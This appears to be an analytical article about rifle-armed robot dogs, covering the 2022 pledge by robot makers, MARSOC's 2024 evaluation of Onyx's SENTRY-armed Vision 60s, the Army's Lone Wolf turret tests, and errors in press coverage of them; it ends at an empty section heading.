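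Unlike most campaigning on the subject, the pledge covers remotely operated robots as well as autonomous ones, so a Spot with a rifle like the SPUR would break it. Clearpath's earlier policy was narrower. *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, Morley's interview with the company's co-founder, described it as a refusal to work on lethal autonomous systems, which would not have ruled out a remote-controlled gun.

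Apart from physical harm, the companies' main reason was public trust. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios that people need to be able to trust the technology if society is to accept it broadly. This is partly a commercial argument, and a reasonable one for a company that sells robots to factories and warehouses. If one company's armed robot makes people afraid of all four-legged robots, the other makers' business suffers. But people already distrusted unarmed robots. The New York Police Department ended its trial of an unarmed robot dog in April 2021 after protests, six months before the SPUR exhibit.

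The companies limited the letter's scope by stating that they "are not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Reporters disagreed about what this meant. Fortune (2022) took the companies to accept armed robots in government hands and to oppose them only for private citizens and companies. Task & Purpose's *Companies behind robot dogs asks countries not to arm the robot dogs* presented the letter as a request to the world's militaries.

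The signatories' promise not to arm their own robots has no exception for government buyers, so an army could not get Boston Dynamics' help in arming a Spot. The exception applies only to what the companies will criticize, and it covers weapons such as the armed drones that air forces already fly. It is unclear whether a Vision 60 with a rifle counted as an "existing technology" in October 2022, when it had been exhibited but had no known military user.

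The letter doesn't name Ghost. Seitz, in *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun on*, thought its mention of people who had publicized "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots" was a criticism of the company. Playter's statement to Axios suggests otherwise, because he spoke of individuals, and the SPUR was a product that two defense companies had built as a weapon. The description better fits the artists' collective MSCHF, which in 2021 put a paintball gun on a Spot and let internet users control it. Even so, the appeal for similar pledges from "every organization" plainly included Ghost, which didn't sign.

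Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter in the campaign's *Robotics industry takes a stand*, but listed its gaps. The letter leaves the companies free to work with armies and police on other kinds of robot, and it does not bind Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai. Hyundai's subsidiary Hyundai Rotem was developing an armed walking military robot and had based another military robot on Spot. Connolly favors a new international law to keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

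The pledge is also hard to enforce. Open Robotics admitted in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that its software licenses are so permissive that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to keep the software out of weapons. Hardware on open sale poses the same problem. Videos later showed the Chinese army testing armed Unitree robots. 34th Street reported that Unitree was collaborating with the military on them, which would break the pledge. The videos alone don't prove collaboration, because an army can buy a commercial robot and arm it without the maker's help, in which case Unitree would not have broken the pledge.

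### Ghost's case for leaving the decision to governments

Ghost's fullest reply is *Robots in the Real World*, an undated statement of principles that mentions events of 2024 and so came well after the pledge. The company applauds the pledge's spirit but objects that it never defines "general purpose", and cites the Chinese videos as proof of how little the pledge achieved. It argues that in a democracy, elected governments should set weapons policy, not individual companies. It points to Directive 3000.09 and to the State Department's control over which countries may buy American technology.

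The complaint about the definition of "general-purpose robot" is fair. The letter's reference to robots "widely available to the public" gives some idea of what the term means, but that probably helps Ghost. Parikh said the company sold only to the American and allied governments, so Ghost could have argued that the Vision 60 was not a general-purpose robot in the letter's sense.

The argument about democracy is strong against a company that tries to decide a country's defense policy, because a robot maker has no mandate to decide what soldiers may carry, while voters can at least remove a government. But a company that refuses to arm its own product isn't setting policy for anyone else. Boston Dynamics states in its ethical principles that it works with federal, state and local governments on terms that prohibit weaponization, and the Pentagon can still buy a Vision 60. Ghost also made a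 choice when it exhibited the rifle, since no law required it to.

The rules Ghost cites also leave gaps. The directive binds the Defense Department, not the police forces that worried Koditschek or a foreign army that already owns the robot. Export licensing partly covers foreign armies, but the public has to rely on city councils and state legislatures to restrict the police. San Francisco came within one vote of allowing lethal police robots.

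Parikh had told TechCrunch more bluntly that Ghost doesn't make the weapons and is "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots". Seitz quoted this beside the news of the pledge, but it can't have been a reply, because Parikh had died early in 2022, before the pledge.

### Legs, dogs and science fiction

Parikh also pointed out that the Washington show was full of armed robots on wheels and tracks, but people had singled out his. He blamed an emotional response to a machine that looks like an animal, along with decades of films about dangerous robots. He said elsewhere that legs evoke "evolutionary memories of predators".

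The comparison partly supports him. If people objected to remotely fired guns in general, they could have objected to many others. Jacob Carpenter noted that QinetiQ, the Army's leading supplier of armed ground vehicles, sold a robot that could carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher, and hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it.

But the Vision 60 differed from the tracked machines in several ways. It was new as a gun carrier, Ghost had promoted it on Twitter, and New Yorkers had been arguing about a police robot dog only months before. It could also climb stairs, and someone who fears an armed robot for that reason is responding to what it can do. Parikh implied that the alarm was irrational, but it would not be if people feared the legs for this reason.

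The essay in The Conversation agreed that the robot's shape matters, but attributed the reaction to its resemblance to a dog rather than a predator. It argued that because dogs make their own decisions, people assume a dog-shaped gun does too. As evidence, it cited the sympathy many viewers felt for a dog-like robot that Boston Dynamics staff kicked in a 2015 video to show how stable it was. That sympathy is hard to reconcile with the predator explanation, since people don't usually pity predators they fear. Ghost seems to have seen the problem early. Parikh told Digital Trends in 2020 that "we try not to refer to them as robot dogs".

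The essay also suggested that armed robots, if they must exist, should look like pets, because people feel responsible for what their pets do. The idea is ingenious but doubtful. If the dog shape makes people think the machine decides for itself, they might just as easily blame the machine and forget the operator.

The influence of science fiction is harder to test, because a person who mentions RoboCop may have got the fear from the film or may only be using the film to describe it. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and wondered whether people would fear such machines at all without the Terminator films. Playter of Boston Dynamics, which signed the pledge that Ghost did not, has also called the idea of robots taking over the world a fantasy fueled by fear.

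Survey experiments offer limited support for this theory. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether survey questions called it a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, not the label, though the label did seem to affect press coverage. Young and Carpenter then tested the influence of science fiction directly, in a survey experiment on the proposed ban that they described in Good Authority. Because they studied a policy debate, any effect they found would not explain why one photograph spread and others didn't.

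Michael Horowitz, the Penn political scientist who later worked with Koditschek on the ethics initiative, reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. Charli Carpenter objected on the same blog (2016) that his scenarios all favored the weapons. She argued that describing them going haywire or slaughtering civilians would have pushed opinion the other way, so the best guide is how people answer a plain question. Her criticism is a good one if the aim is to find out what the public thinks. Horowitz's result still helps in judging the makers' replies, because "keep our people from getting hurt" is an argument from necessity, and his findings suggest that it would persuade some people.

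These surveys covered weapons that, unlike the SPUR, choose their own targets, and they date from well before the exhibit. To test Parikh's theory properly, researchers would need to show people the same rifle under the same human control on a tracked vehicle, a dog-like robot and a legged robot that resembles no animal, and ask how much each worried them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

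## Statements by Onyx and the Marines about the 2024 evaluation

Many critics of the SPUR in 2021 worried more about a later rifle that would find its own targets than about the SPUR itself. Such a gun drew public attention in May 2024 at SOF Week, a special operations conference in Tampa, Florida. Eric Shell, head of business development at Onyx Industries, told The War Zone there that MARSOC, the Marine Corps' special operations force, had two Vision 60s armed with his company's SENTRY system. Altman and Parken (2024) published his account in *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* on May 7 and added MARSOC's reply the next day.

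Nearly everything public about the evaluation comes from that one article, which contains a salesman's remarks and a five-sentence statement from the command. The two are not entirely consistent.

### Shell's account

According to Shell, one of the two guns fired 7.62×39 mm, the AK-47 cartridge, and the other fired 6.5 mm Creedmoor, like the SPUR. He said the robots were "doing tunnel work, as well as perimeter security," but could not say where. He also said that an unspecified number of Vision 60s with SENTRY were being tested for perimeter security at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas.

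Altman and Parken wrote that MARSOC appeared to be the first US military organization to use robot dogs armed with rifles. They also wrote that a video Onyx had posted on LinkedIn showed one of MARSOC's robots. The photograph at the top of their article came from Onyx too. These pictures give little independent support to Shell's claim about who had the robots, because Onyx supplied both the pictures and the claim.

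Other Marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot on September 9, 2023. Marty (2023) photographed the test in *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat*. The robot was a Chinese-made Unitree Go1, not a Vision 60, according to The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher*.

### MARSOC's reply

MARSOC answered some of Shell's claims and passed over others.

| Shell's claim | MARSOC's reply, May 8, 2024 | Effect on the claim |
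|---|---|---|
| MARSOC has Vision 60s | It is evaluating "the Q-UGV"; it names no maker or model | Confirms most of it |
| The robots are in use | They are "under evaluation", and MARSOC is not fielding them "at this time" | Disputes it, if "in use" meant regular service |
| Two of them carry SENTRY guns, in two calibers | Weapons are one of many potential payloads | Leaves it open |
| They do tunnel work and perimeter security | Onyx's comments may reflect the company's "current or future offerings" | Casts doubt without denying it |
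| A person decides whether to fire | MARSOC follows all Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons | Leaves it open |
| Robots with SENTRY are on trial at Dyess | Nothing | Leaves it open |

The disagreement over "in use" may be smaller than it looks. The phrase was the reporters' paraphrase of Shell, and before MARSOC replied, they had judged that the command was probably testing the two robots. Trials don't count as fielding, so MARSOC could have regularly tested armed robots in tunnels and still truthfully said it was not fielding them.

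The word "evaluation" could also cover real missions. HeliOps reported that when the Pentagon cleared a different armed quadruped for trials with special operations units in 2026, the clearance covered "combat evaluations". MARSOC didn't say that its tunnels were on a training ground, though that is much more likely, given that there were only two armed robots and nobody has reported one in combat.

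MARSOC called weapons a "potential" payload and listed surveillance equipment and electronic warfare, which includes jamming, as others. That wording fits whether or not its robots had ever carried guns. If none had, MARSOC could have ended the story by saying so. Press officers often avoid discussing equipment anyway, so the omission is only moderate evidence that some robots were armed. Shell also gave a specific number and two calibers, and a salesman who invents such details about a customer risks losing that customer. On balance, MARSOC probably did have two Vision 60s with SENTRY guns, and was probably only trying them out.

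MARSOC ended by warning that Onyx's remarks "should not be construed as a capability" or as a singular interest in one use. In military usage, a capability includes trained people, and usually supplies and procedures, as well as a machine that can do the job. MARSOC was denying that it had an armed robot force for tunnels, not that a Vision 60 could carry a rifle into one.

A little evidence suggests that the command's interest in weapons went beyond keeping its options open. *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*, White's article for the defense publisher Janes, cites an unnamed defense source as saying that MARSOC was leading the work on armed robot dogs within its parent organization, US Special Operations Command. White's updated version omits this sentence and instead describes a contract with another company. Janes may have cut the sentence for space or because it was wrong, so it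 is weak evidence.

### The parts of SENTRY

Onyx developed SENTRY with OKSI, a defense technology company. It combines a remotely fired gun, a motorized mount and a camera system with target-detection software.

Onyx calls the gun the Remote Actuated Weapon, or RAW, and offers it in various calibers, which would explain why MARSOC's two robots had different calibers. The mount, the X360, turns a full circle and has 40 degrees of elevation, according to Soldier Systems' *ONYX Remotely Actuated Weapon*, a report from the Army association's 2022 show. The gun can therefore turn while the robot stands still.

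The mount also has what Onyx calls "slew-to-cue" automation, which automatically turns it toward something a sensor has detected. The published descriptions suggest that the gun and the cameras move together. If they do, the muzzle may already be pointing at a person when the operator first learns the person is there. That would be a safety problem even if the gun never fires without permission, because soldiers learn not to point a loaded weapon at anything they don't intend to shoot.

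The operator can partly deal with this by setting left and right limits for the gun's sectors of fire, according to *X360 Gimbal*, a product page from Scopex, Onyx's French distributor. Such limits can keep a gun on a tripod from swinging toward friendly troops, but if they were measured from a robot's body, they would turn with the robot unless software corrected for the movement. Scopex doesn't mention any such correction.

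The camera system is called the Digital Imaging System. OKSI's *Intelligent Remote Weapon System* lists day and thermal cameras and a built-in processor for the AI software. The system estimates a target's distance by passive ranging, without a laser beam that an enemy could detect. It then marks the target on ATAK, a map application that American troops carry on phones and tablets. Other people on the network can see the mark without the video behind it, and they may treat it as more certain than the operator would.

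The detection software was fairly new when MARSOC tried it. At the 2022 show the gun was already a working prototype, but Onyx was still developing the software that would alert the user to what the cameras saw. The company launched SENTRY in 2023 and demonstrated it to the Air Force in Las Vegas in January 2024. In a company announcement, published by sUAS News as *Onyx Competes in AFWERX Challenge, Presents SENTRY RWS Remote Weapon System*, founder Michael Cadice spoke of "accelerating the path to a fully deployed solution". By Onyx's own account, then, the product was unfinished, or at least not fully deployed, less than four months before Shell spoke in Tampa. Neither company seems to have published how often the software misses a person or mistakes something else for one.

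### From scanning to firing

SENTRY begins with what OKSI calls "autonomous sector scanning", so the operator presumably gives the system an arc to watch and the mount sweeps the cameras across it. The software detects objects and sorts them into classes; Shell named drones, people and vehicles. It then locks on and keeps the cameras, and probably the gun, pointed at the target as it moves. It alerts the operator, and if the operator approves, the gun fires. Shell called this man-in-the-loop fire control.

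SENTRY automates much of the targeting. Its software searches for, detects and tracks targets, and the operator comes in near the end, when a target is already on the screen. The operator can also take control earlier, since both OKSI and Scopex advertise active control as an alternative. The makers of the SPUR, by contrast, said that its operator did all the searching and aiming.

Software can recognize a person much more easily than an enemy, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that SENTRY can tell a fighter from a civilian, or a Marine who has gone around a corner from the man the Marines are looking for. OKSI calls what the system reports a "threat", but recognizing a human figure doesn't establish that the person is one. The operator alone must decide that, and may have only a thermal image to go on.

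Shell's account also leaves unclear whether one approval releases a single shot or lets the gun keep firing until the target falls, and whether the operator can withdraw approval after giving it. Altman and Parken report nothing on either point, and Onyx's announcement and OKSI's page don't cover them.

It is also unclear what happens when the radio link fails. Shell said an operator could run SENTRY over "any comms network" and "from anywhere in the world". Distance keeps the operator out of danger, but it also adds delay. A signal sent through a high-orbit communications satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, so when a command to fire arrives, the picture it was based on is about half a second old. In that time a walking person moves about 70 centimeters. Tracking software can follow the movement, but it can't help much if the person has raised both hands or a child has stepped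 in front.

Tunnels make the radio link even harder to maintain because rock and concrete block the signal. OKSI lists a secure mobile ad hoc network (MANET) among SENTRY's parts. Each radio in such a network relays messages for the others, so a team could in principle leave a chain of radios behind the robot as it goes in. By Shell's description, SENTRY should not fire if the chain breaks, but neither Onyx nor OKSI has described how the system enforces that.

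### The phrase "assign and forget"

Scopex's *Remote Tactical Sentry System*, which describes SENTRY on a tripod, seems to contradict the man-in-the-loop account. Scopex writes that the operator can "assign and forget, or actively control this heavy hitting system", and that the system "can operate autonomously or be controlled remotely by the user." A reader could easily think this means the gun fires by itself.

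The phrase has at least four possible meanings. The operator might assign the system an arc to watch and forget about it until an alert comes, or assign a target for the cameras to follow. The operator might also assign a target for the gun to attack without further approval when it gets a clear shot, or assign an area and let the gun attack whatever it finds there. Only the last would clearly make SENTRY an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because in the other cases the gun either doesn't fire by itself or fires only at a target a person has selected.

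The wording around the phrase favors the milder meanings. Scopex didn't invent the phrase, which OKSI also uses on a page about the camera system. That page says that marking targets on the map lets the operator assign and forget or actively control "any remotely operated system". OKSI and Scopex both list the system's autonomous functions as scanning, detecting, classifying, tracking and reporting. Neither list includes firing, and a company willing to call its product a "heavy hitting system" would probably have mentioned that the gun could shoot without permission. Scopex's page on the mount says that a user can move the mount by remote control, by a cable or "autonomously through algorithms", so the choice between autonomous and remote operation may only concern who turns the mount.

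Onyx's January 2024 announcement is clearer than the distributor's sales text. It describes automated detection and recognition "while keeping the human in the loop". Soldier Systems' *Battlefield Technology Focus* reported that the system was displayed with the same description that month at SHOT Show, a firearms trade fair. Onyx makes the gun, so it is a better authority on how it fires than a distributor, whose text could have lost some meaning in translation between English and French.

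None of this proves that SENTRY cannot fire by itself. The gun fires on a remote command, and in principle software could send that command instead of a person. The published texts don't describe any safeguard against that.

Even a complete list of SENTRY's modes would not show which one MARSOC used. The Marines could have switched off automatic scanning and steered the gun by hand, or received a version with different software from the one on Scopex's tripod. They could also have run the whole evaluation without live ammunition. MARSOC has said that it follows Pentagon policy, but that doesn't establish which mode it used.

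Shell's statement that a person decides whether to fire calls for the same caution, because he was describing a product and not a particular Marine approving a shot. Still, it is the likelier account of what happened at MARSOC. It agrees with everything Onyx had published, and a gun that attacked people on its own would have needed senior approval, which is a lot to seek for a trial of two robots.

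### The robots at Dyess

Shell's claim about Dyess has less supporting evidence than his claim about MARSOC. Ghost Robotics' robots were certainly at the base. Dyess Air Force Base's *Robot dogs modernize security patrols at Dyess* (2022) announced that the 7th Security Forces Squadron would start a trial on August 5, 2022, by training with newly bought robots. Stars and Stripes (2022) identified them as Vision 60s and reported that the Air Force limited them to "a watchdog role". A company spokesman listed equipment that the robots could carry but did not mention a rifle.

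The squadron's commander, Major Scott Hlavin, said such technology would help his troops "find, fix and finish", a military phrase in which "finish" means to kill or capture. But he was talking about what the base's defenders could do with better warning, and neither he nor the Air Force mentioned arming the robots.

All this was almost two years before Shell spoke, and the base may have added SENTRY since. Onyx had certainly been seeking the Air Force's business. Its Las Vegas demonstration was for AFWERX, the service's innovation arm, at an event about equipment for temporary bases. But that demonstration is not evidence of a trial at a bomber base in Texas, and there seems to be no Air Force statement confirming one.

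Shell could also have been right even if the robots at Dyess had no guns. In the same conversation, he pointed out that SENTRY comes in a version with cameras and no weapon. Altman and Parken wrote that the robots at Dyess had "the SENTRY system". They gave calibers for MARSOC's two robots but not for these. A Vision 60 with the camera version would fit both Shell's remark about perimeter security and the watchdog role that the Air Force had described. Shell may therefore not have claimed that Dyess was a second place with armed robots, and anyone who cites it as one is making an assumption.

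### Errors in the coverage

Most outlets based their reports on The War Zone's article, and some changed its content. *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system*, published by the German technology site Heise, opened by stating that the Marines were testing two robots that "can autonomously engage military targets", but that the Marines did not want to use this function. It said that a person would normally control firing, but that the robot could also attack "completely autonomously (Assign and Forget)".

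Heise reported the most alarming interpretation of the distributor's phrase as a feature of the Marines' robots. It also reported that the Marines didn't want to use an autonomous firing mode, though MARSOC had never said that, or even that it had such a mode. There is no public evidence that either robot attacked a target by itself, or that either fired at anything during the evaluation.

The War Zone's article may have contributed to the confusion. It called SENTRY an "autonomous weapon system" one sentence before explaining that the operator decides whether to engage. SENTRY, as Shell described it, is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions.

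Army Recognition's *US Marine Special Forces Tests New Robot Dogs with Weapon Systems* (2024) describes the firing sequence correctly but reports that the robots were "in service with MARSOC", which is nearly the opposite of what MARSOC had said. The article also describes the robots as being tested, which suggests careless phrasing more than a belief that the Marines had adopted them.

The technology site Ars Technica made an error in the other direction. Its report also reached readers through Slashdot's *Robot Dogs Armed With AI-aimed Rifles Undergo US Marines Special Ops Evaluation*. The full text, which Stare Into The Lights My Pretties reposted under the same title, adds that SENTRY cannot decide to fire autonomously. That may be true, but Shell described how the system works with a person in control, and The War Zone did not quote him or MARSOC as saying that it couldn't work any other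 way. The headline's "AI-aimed" is fair, since the software does lock on to targets.

The Decoder's *Rifle-carrying robot dogs first shown in 2021* avoided all these mistakes despite being short. It reported that the guns were "supposedly able to identify targets independently before a human operator grants fire permission", attributed the claim about the two rifles to Shell, and included MARSOC's statement that it was only evaluating the robots.

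### After May 2024

Neither MARSOC nor Onyx seems to have announced how the evaluation ended. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested*, a later article about the Army's trials, still reported that MARSOC "has been evaluating" Vision 60s with rifles and gave no result. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the command bought more of the robots, returned them or issued them to a unit.

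As of December 2025, there was no formal military requirement for four-legged robots, so wide adoption is unlikely. Special operations units were due to receive a different armed quadruped in 2026, Skyborne Technologies' CODiAQ, and HeliOps' report on it mentions neither SENTRY nor MARSOC. The Marines may have lost interest in the Onyx gun or carried on without publicity. MARSOC's statement of May 8, 2024, is still its fullest account.

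## Official images and accounts of the Army's rifle-turret tests

The pictures of MARSOC's armed robots came from Onyx, but the US Army took its own photos and video of its rifle-carrying Vision 60 and published them online. The name Lone Wolf appeared with the Army's robot three times: at a reception for lawmakers in July 2023, at an exercise in New York State in the summer of 2024, and in Saudi Arabia that September. The pictures show the equipment fairly well, but the Army published only a sentence or two with each. Reporters supplied the other details and misstated the purpose of the Saudi test.

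### The 2023 display and the XM7 proposal

At a reception on July 26, 2023, the Army showed lawmakers a Vision 60 that *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry* (Roaten, 2023) identified as the service's "lone wolf" robot. Bhavanjot Singh, a technical manager at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), said there that the Army was fitting the robot with sensors for reconnaissance and other missions. It was also exploring whether the robot could carry the XM7, a new 6.8 mm infantry rifle meant to replace the M4 carbine. The Army had already experimented with an M4A1, a version of the M4, on the robot.

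Singh described a "battle buddy" for soldiers on foot. It would cross ground that wheeled vehicles can't, and the Army hoped to make it cheap enough to lose in place of a soldier. Roaten's report doesn't mention shooting at drones, which became the usual explanation for the gun a year later.

The XM7 proposal attracted a good deal of attention, although the Army was only exploring it. Giant Freakin Robot's *Armed Robot Dogs With Mounted Rifles Become Real* quotes Tim Ryder, a DEVCOM spokesman, as saying that such demonstrations "don't necessarily represent or result in formal service-wide research programs or investments". Officials on the robotics program thought armed robot dogs might be at least a decade from deploying with soldiers. One of them, Milot Resyli, cited legged robots' limited running time, payload and power. No public photograph seems to show an XM7 on a Vision 60, and the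 rifles in the 2024 pictures are of the older pattern.

Meanwhile, the Army kept using the robot for scouting. According to The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024), the Army sent a Ghost quadruped into a mock urban assault at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2024 and described such machines as soldiers' "eyes and ears".

### Operation Hard Kill

The rifle turret appeared at Fort Drum, New York, during Operation Hard Kill, a live-fire exercise on countering small drones. The exercise ran from July 24 to August 9, 2024, according to the U.S. Army's *10th Mountain Division Transforms the Tactical Advantage in Autonomous Surveillance* (2024). "Hard kill" means physically destroying a threat rather than jamming it. DEVCOM ran the exercise with the 10th Mountain Division, which is based at Fort Drum.

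*Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* (Trevithick, 2024) gives the most detailed reading of the Army's images. The turret sat on the front of the robot's back and held a rifle of the AR-15 family, which includes the M16 and M4. A large electro-optical sight with "Lone Wolf" written on its side sat on top of the gun. Its big front lens suggested to Trevithick that it could detect heat as well as visible light. A laser aiming device was attached to the side, and what looked like a small action camera stood on a mast at the robot's rear.

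The turret also bore the logo of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of research for the military. The logo is decent evidence that the laboratory was involved in the turret, but its role could have been anything from designing the whole system to writing some of its software. Trevithick asked the laboratory about the robot and reported no answer.

An Army video appeared to show people controlling the gun with tablet-like devices. Novinska (2024), the sergeant who made the one-minute film on August 1, credited soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division and DEVCOM's Armaments Center with contributing to "innovative unmanned capabilities". A photograph in *10th Mountain Division and DEVCOM collaborate to counter UAS threats* (Estrada, 2024) shows Novinska filming the robot that day, and its caption describes a robot armed with a rifle "operated by industry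 partners". The people with the tablets may therefore have been contractors. If so, the video shows the makers running their own prototype and is little evidence of how well a tired infantryman could use it.

A week later, soldiers, senior leaders and industry partners watched a demonstration of "the Lone Wolf weapon system", according to a caption by Bowers (2024) in *Operation Hard Kill*. The name "Lone Wolf" was used for the robot in 2023, and a year later it was on the sight and in the Army's name for the weapon. It may have been a project name covering all three. Reporters have used it for the robot, the turret and the sight, so the shared name doesn't prove that the 2023 display included the turret seen in 2024.

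None of these captions describes the robot shooting at a drone or at anything else. They give the purpose of the exercise, and Bowers doesn't mention drones at all. Trevithick took the robot to be a drone hunter, which was reasonable at an exercise about drones. The Army could have brought the gun to Fort Drum to shoot at drones, or because a live-fire event with visiting commanders was a convenient place to show it.

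### Red Sands and the correction

The same ambiguity caused a mistake the following month. On September 18, 2024, an Army photographer took a picture of a Vision 60 with the rifle and turret at the Red Sands Integrated Experimentation Center, a joint American and Saudi site in Saudi Arabia for testing defenses against drones. The Army posted the picture eight days later. In the caption, De Dios (2024, *CENTCOM and Saudi Arabian Armed Forces Conduct Third Iteration of Red Sands*) wrote only that a Q-UGV "goes over rehearsals" at the center, without mentioning artificial intelligence or a target. But the title of the set of seven pictures described the event as a counter-drone exercise.

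The Aviationist reported on the pictures on September 30. It wrote that "it could be assumed" the Army meant the robot to shoot down drones, given the exercise and the robot's earlier appearance at Fort Drum. It added that nobody knew how autonomous the gun was.

Military.com's *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) reported that the Army had sent at least one armed robot dog to the region for testing as a "fresh counter-drone capability", and that officials had confirmed this. US Army Central, the Army headquarters for the Middle East, then told the site that this was wrong. Its spokesman said the robot was one of several "non-counter-sUAS" systems, meaning systems not for use against small drones, that were tested at Red Sands alongside 15 counter-drone platforms. The gun had engaged several static ground targets, and the spokesman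 would not discuss what the Army might use it for.

Military.com added the statement and an editor's note that the robot "was not tested as an anti-drone measure". It did not correct the opening sentence, so the article still begins with the claim that officials confirmed a counter-drone test, and their denial appears at the bottom.

There are good reasons to believe the correction. US Army Central ran the American side of the event, and its count of 15 counter-drone systems matches the count in its video description, *What is Red Sands?* (Moore, 2024), although both come from the same headquarters. The Army also had little to gain by inventing a robot dog that shoots at ground targets, because that is much harder to defend in public than one that protects troops from drones.

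Another unmanned vehicle at the exercise, Rheinmetall's Mission Master, carried two miniguns and what seemed to The Aviationist to be a small radar for detecting drones. Trevithick mentions no radar on the robot dog. A rifle can be used against drones without a radar if another sensor provides their location, but Trevithick couldn't tell whether this one received such information.

The spokesman's word "engaged" normally means fired at. The Aviationist noticed a yellow device on the rifle's muzzle in the September 18 photograph and took it as a sign that the rifle was a training version of the M4A1. That is consistent with a rehearsal, and the firing the spokesman described may have happened on another day. If the rifle had the yellow device throughout, "engaged" might mean something less than live fire, though that would be an odd use of the word.

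The correction also matters because the Pentagon directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons might cover a gun that shoots at drones but not one that selects people. The Army didn't disclose whether the static targets were human silhouettes, steel plates or old vehicles.

### How the drone story survived

Later reports still said the robot dogs targeted drones, sometimes alongside the denial. SOFX's *Armed Robot Dogs and Apache Helicopters Target Drones* (2024) appeared on November 1, about a month after Military.com's report. Its headline is wrong about the dogs, since its second paragraph quotes US Army Central's term "non-counter-sUAS" and describes static ground targets. SOFX treated the robot as part of "the broader anti-drone trials", which may be why the headline and the denial seemed compatible.

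TechRadar's *US Army tests a new AI-powered robot dog* omitted the correction. It said the robot could shoot down drones and that Army footage showed it "targeting drones with precision". The official Red Sands image of the robot is a still photograph of a rehearsal, and the Army has not described any footage in those terms. The article also dated the test to May 18, four months too early.

Morris, writing for the website Warrior Maven, was more careful and wrote only that the rifle "could be used to shoot down small drones". The article then turned to the Marines' robots, armed with Onyx's SENTRY gun, and explained that those robots cannot fire by themselves. A hurried reader would easily apply that statement to the Army's turret, but no official had said this about it.

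The error also reached a database of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and summarizes them by machine. Its entry *US Army Tests AI-Powered Armed Robot Dogs in Middle East* describes the robots as "part of anti-drone exercises". The exercise was about drones, but readers who don't know about the correction will misunderstand the description. The monitor classed the test as a hazard, its term for something that could plausibly cause harm but has not. That classification doesn't depend on the error. If anything, knowing that the gun shot at ground targets would strengthen the case for it, since the listed harms include civilian casualties.

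SOFX and TechRadar both cite Military.com for the counter-drone test, so their reports do not confirm it independently. Military.com's own editor's note contradicts that account.

### What the photographs can settle

The photographs show that the Army itself had a Vision 60 with a rifle on a turret, which the 2021 exhibit and the Onyx statements could not establish. The Army had the robot at Fort Drum in August 2024, with soldiers and industry staff present, and at Red Sands in September, in what The Aviationist recognized as the same configuration. The dates and places come from the captions, because the images alone are not enough to identify them reliably. The official record for the Red Sands photograph lists an "undisclosed location", so its place comes from the name of the center.

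The tablets are harder to interpret. A person holding one might be steering the robot, turning the turret, choosing a target on the video, approving a target that software had chosen, or just watching. All five would look the same from a few meters away. A recording of the tablet's screen could show what the software marked, what the person pressed and when the gun fired, but the Army has not released one.

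A photograph of a hit would not show how accurate the gun is either, because the number of misses matters as much. US Army Central did not report the number of shots, the number of hits, or the distance. Static targets are also the easiest to hit. A gun that can hit a board at a known place may do badly against a person who runs behind a wall, or against a small, fast drone that could approach from any direction.

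### The basis for "AI-enabled"

Nearly every account of the turret calls it AI-enabled or AI-powered. The earliest known official use of such a description is in Estrada's caption of August 1, 2024, which refers to "an artificial intelligence-enabled rifle" without explaining what the AI did. The caption came from a public affairs unit, and the phrase may well have come from the industry partners at the event. Novinska, who belonged to the same unit, didn't use the phrase in describing the film made that day, and neither did Bowers or De Dios in their captions.

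The trade publication Unmanned Airspace repeated the phrase anyway in its report on Hard Kill. Military.com put the phrase in quotation marks when it noted that the turret in Saudi Arabia appeared to be the one from Fort Drum, but used it without quotation marks in the headline. The article later described an "unspecified AI system" that could "supposedly" identify, track and engage airborne threats. SOFX then inferred from the Fort Drum tests that the AI let the gun "engage fast-moving targets autonomously". The original phrase was vague, and no official had published anything new to support SOFX's claim of autonomy.

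Some independent evidence suggests that the label referred to real software. *Wolf Pack* (Vazquez, 2024), presented at a military vehicle symposium on August 13, 2024, days after Hard Kill ended, describes a project to develop weapon payloads for four-legged robots. The payloads would combine targeting sensors, "narrow AI/ML precision trackers" and advanced fire control with weapons that included the M4. ML stands for machine learning, and a tracker is software that keeps a sight on a moving target. The computing would run on the robot, where space and power are scarce, and a network would let several armed robots coordinate.

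The name, the rifle and the timing all suggest a link with Lone Wolf, although the abstract of Vazquez's paper doesn't mention Lone Wolf or the Vision 60. The abstract describes only what the payloads would do. It supports the idea that people were working on AI tracking for this kind of robot, but doesn't show that the tracker was installed, switched on or working at Fort Drum.

Even if the tracker worked, a person could still make every decision to fire. Trevithick compared the system to the SMASH sights made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, which recognize targets and help a soldier aim. A rifle with such a sight is AI-enabled in an ordinary sense. The label therefore most likely means that software helped to find, follow or aim at a target, but the evidence doesn't show which. The test in Saudi Arabia adds little evidence because the target was stationary and needed hardly any tracking.

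### Appearances in 2025 and 2026

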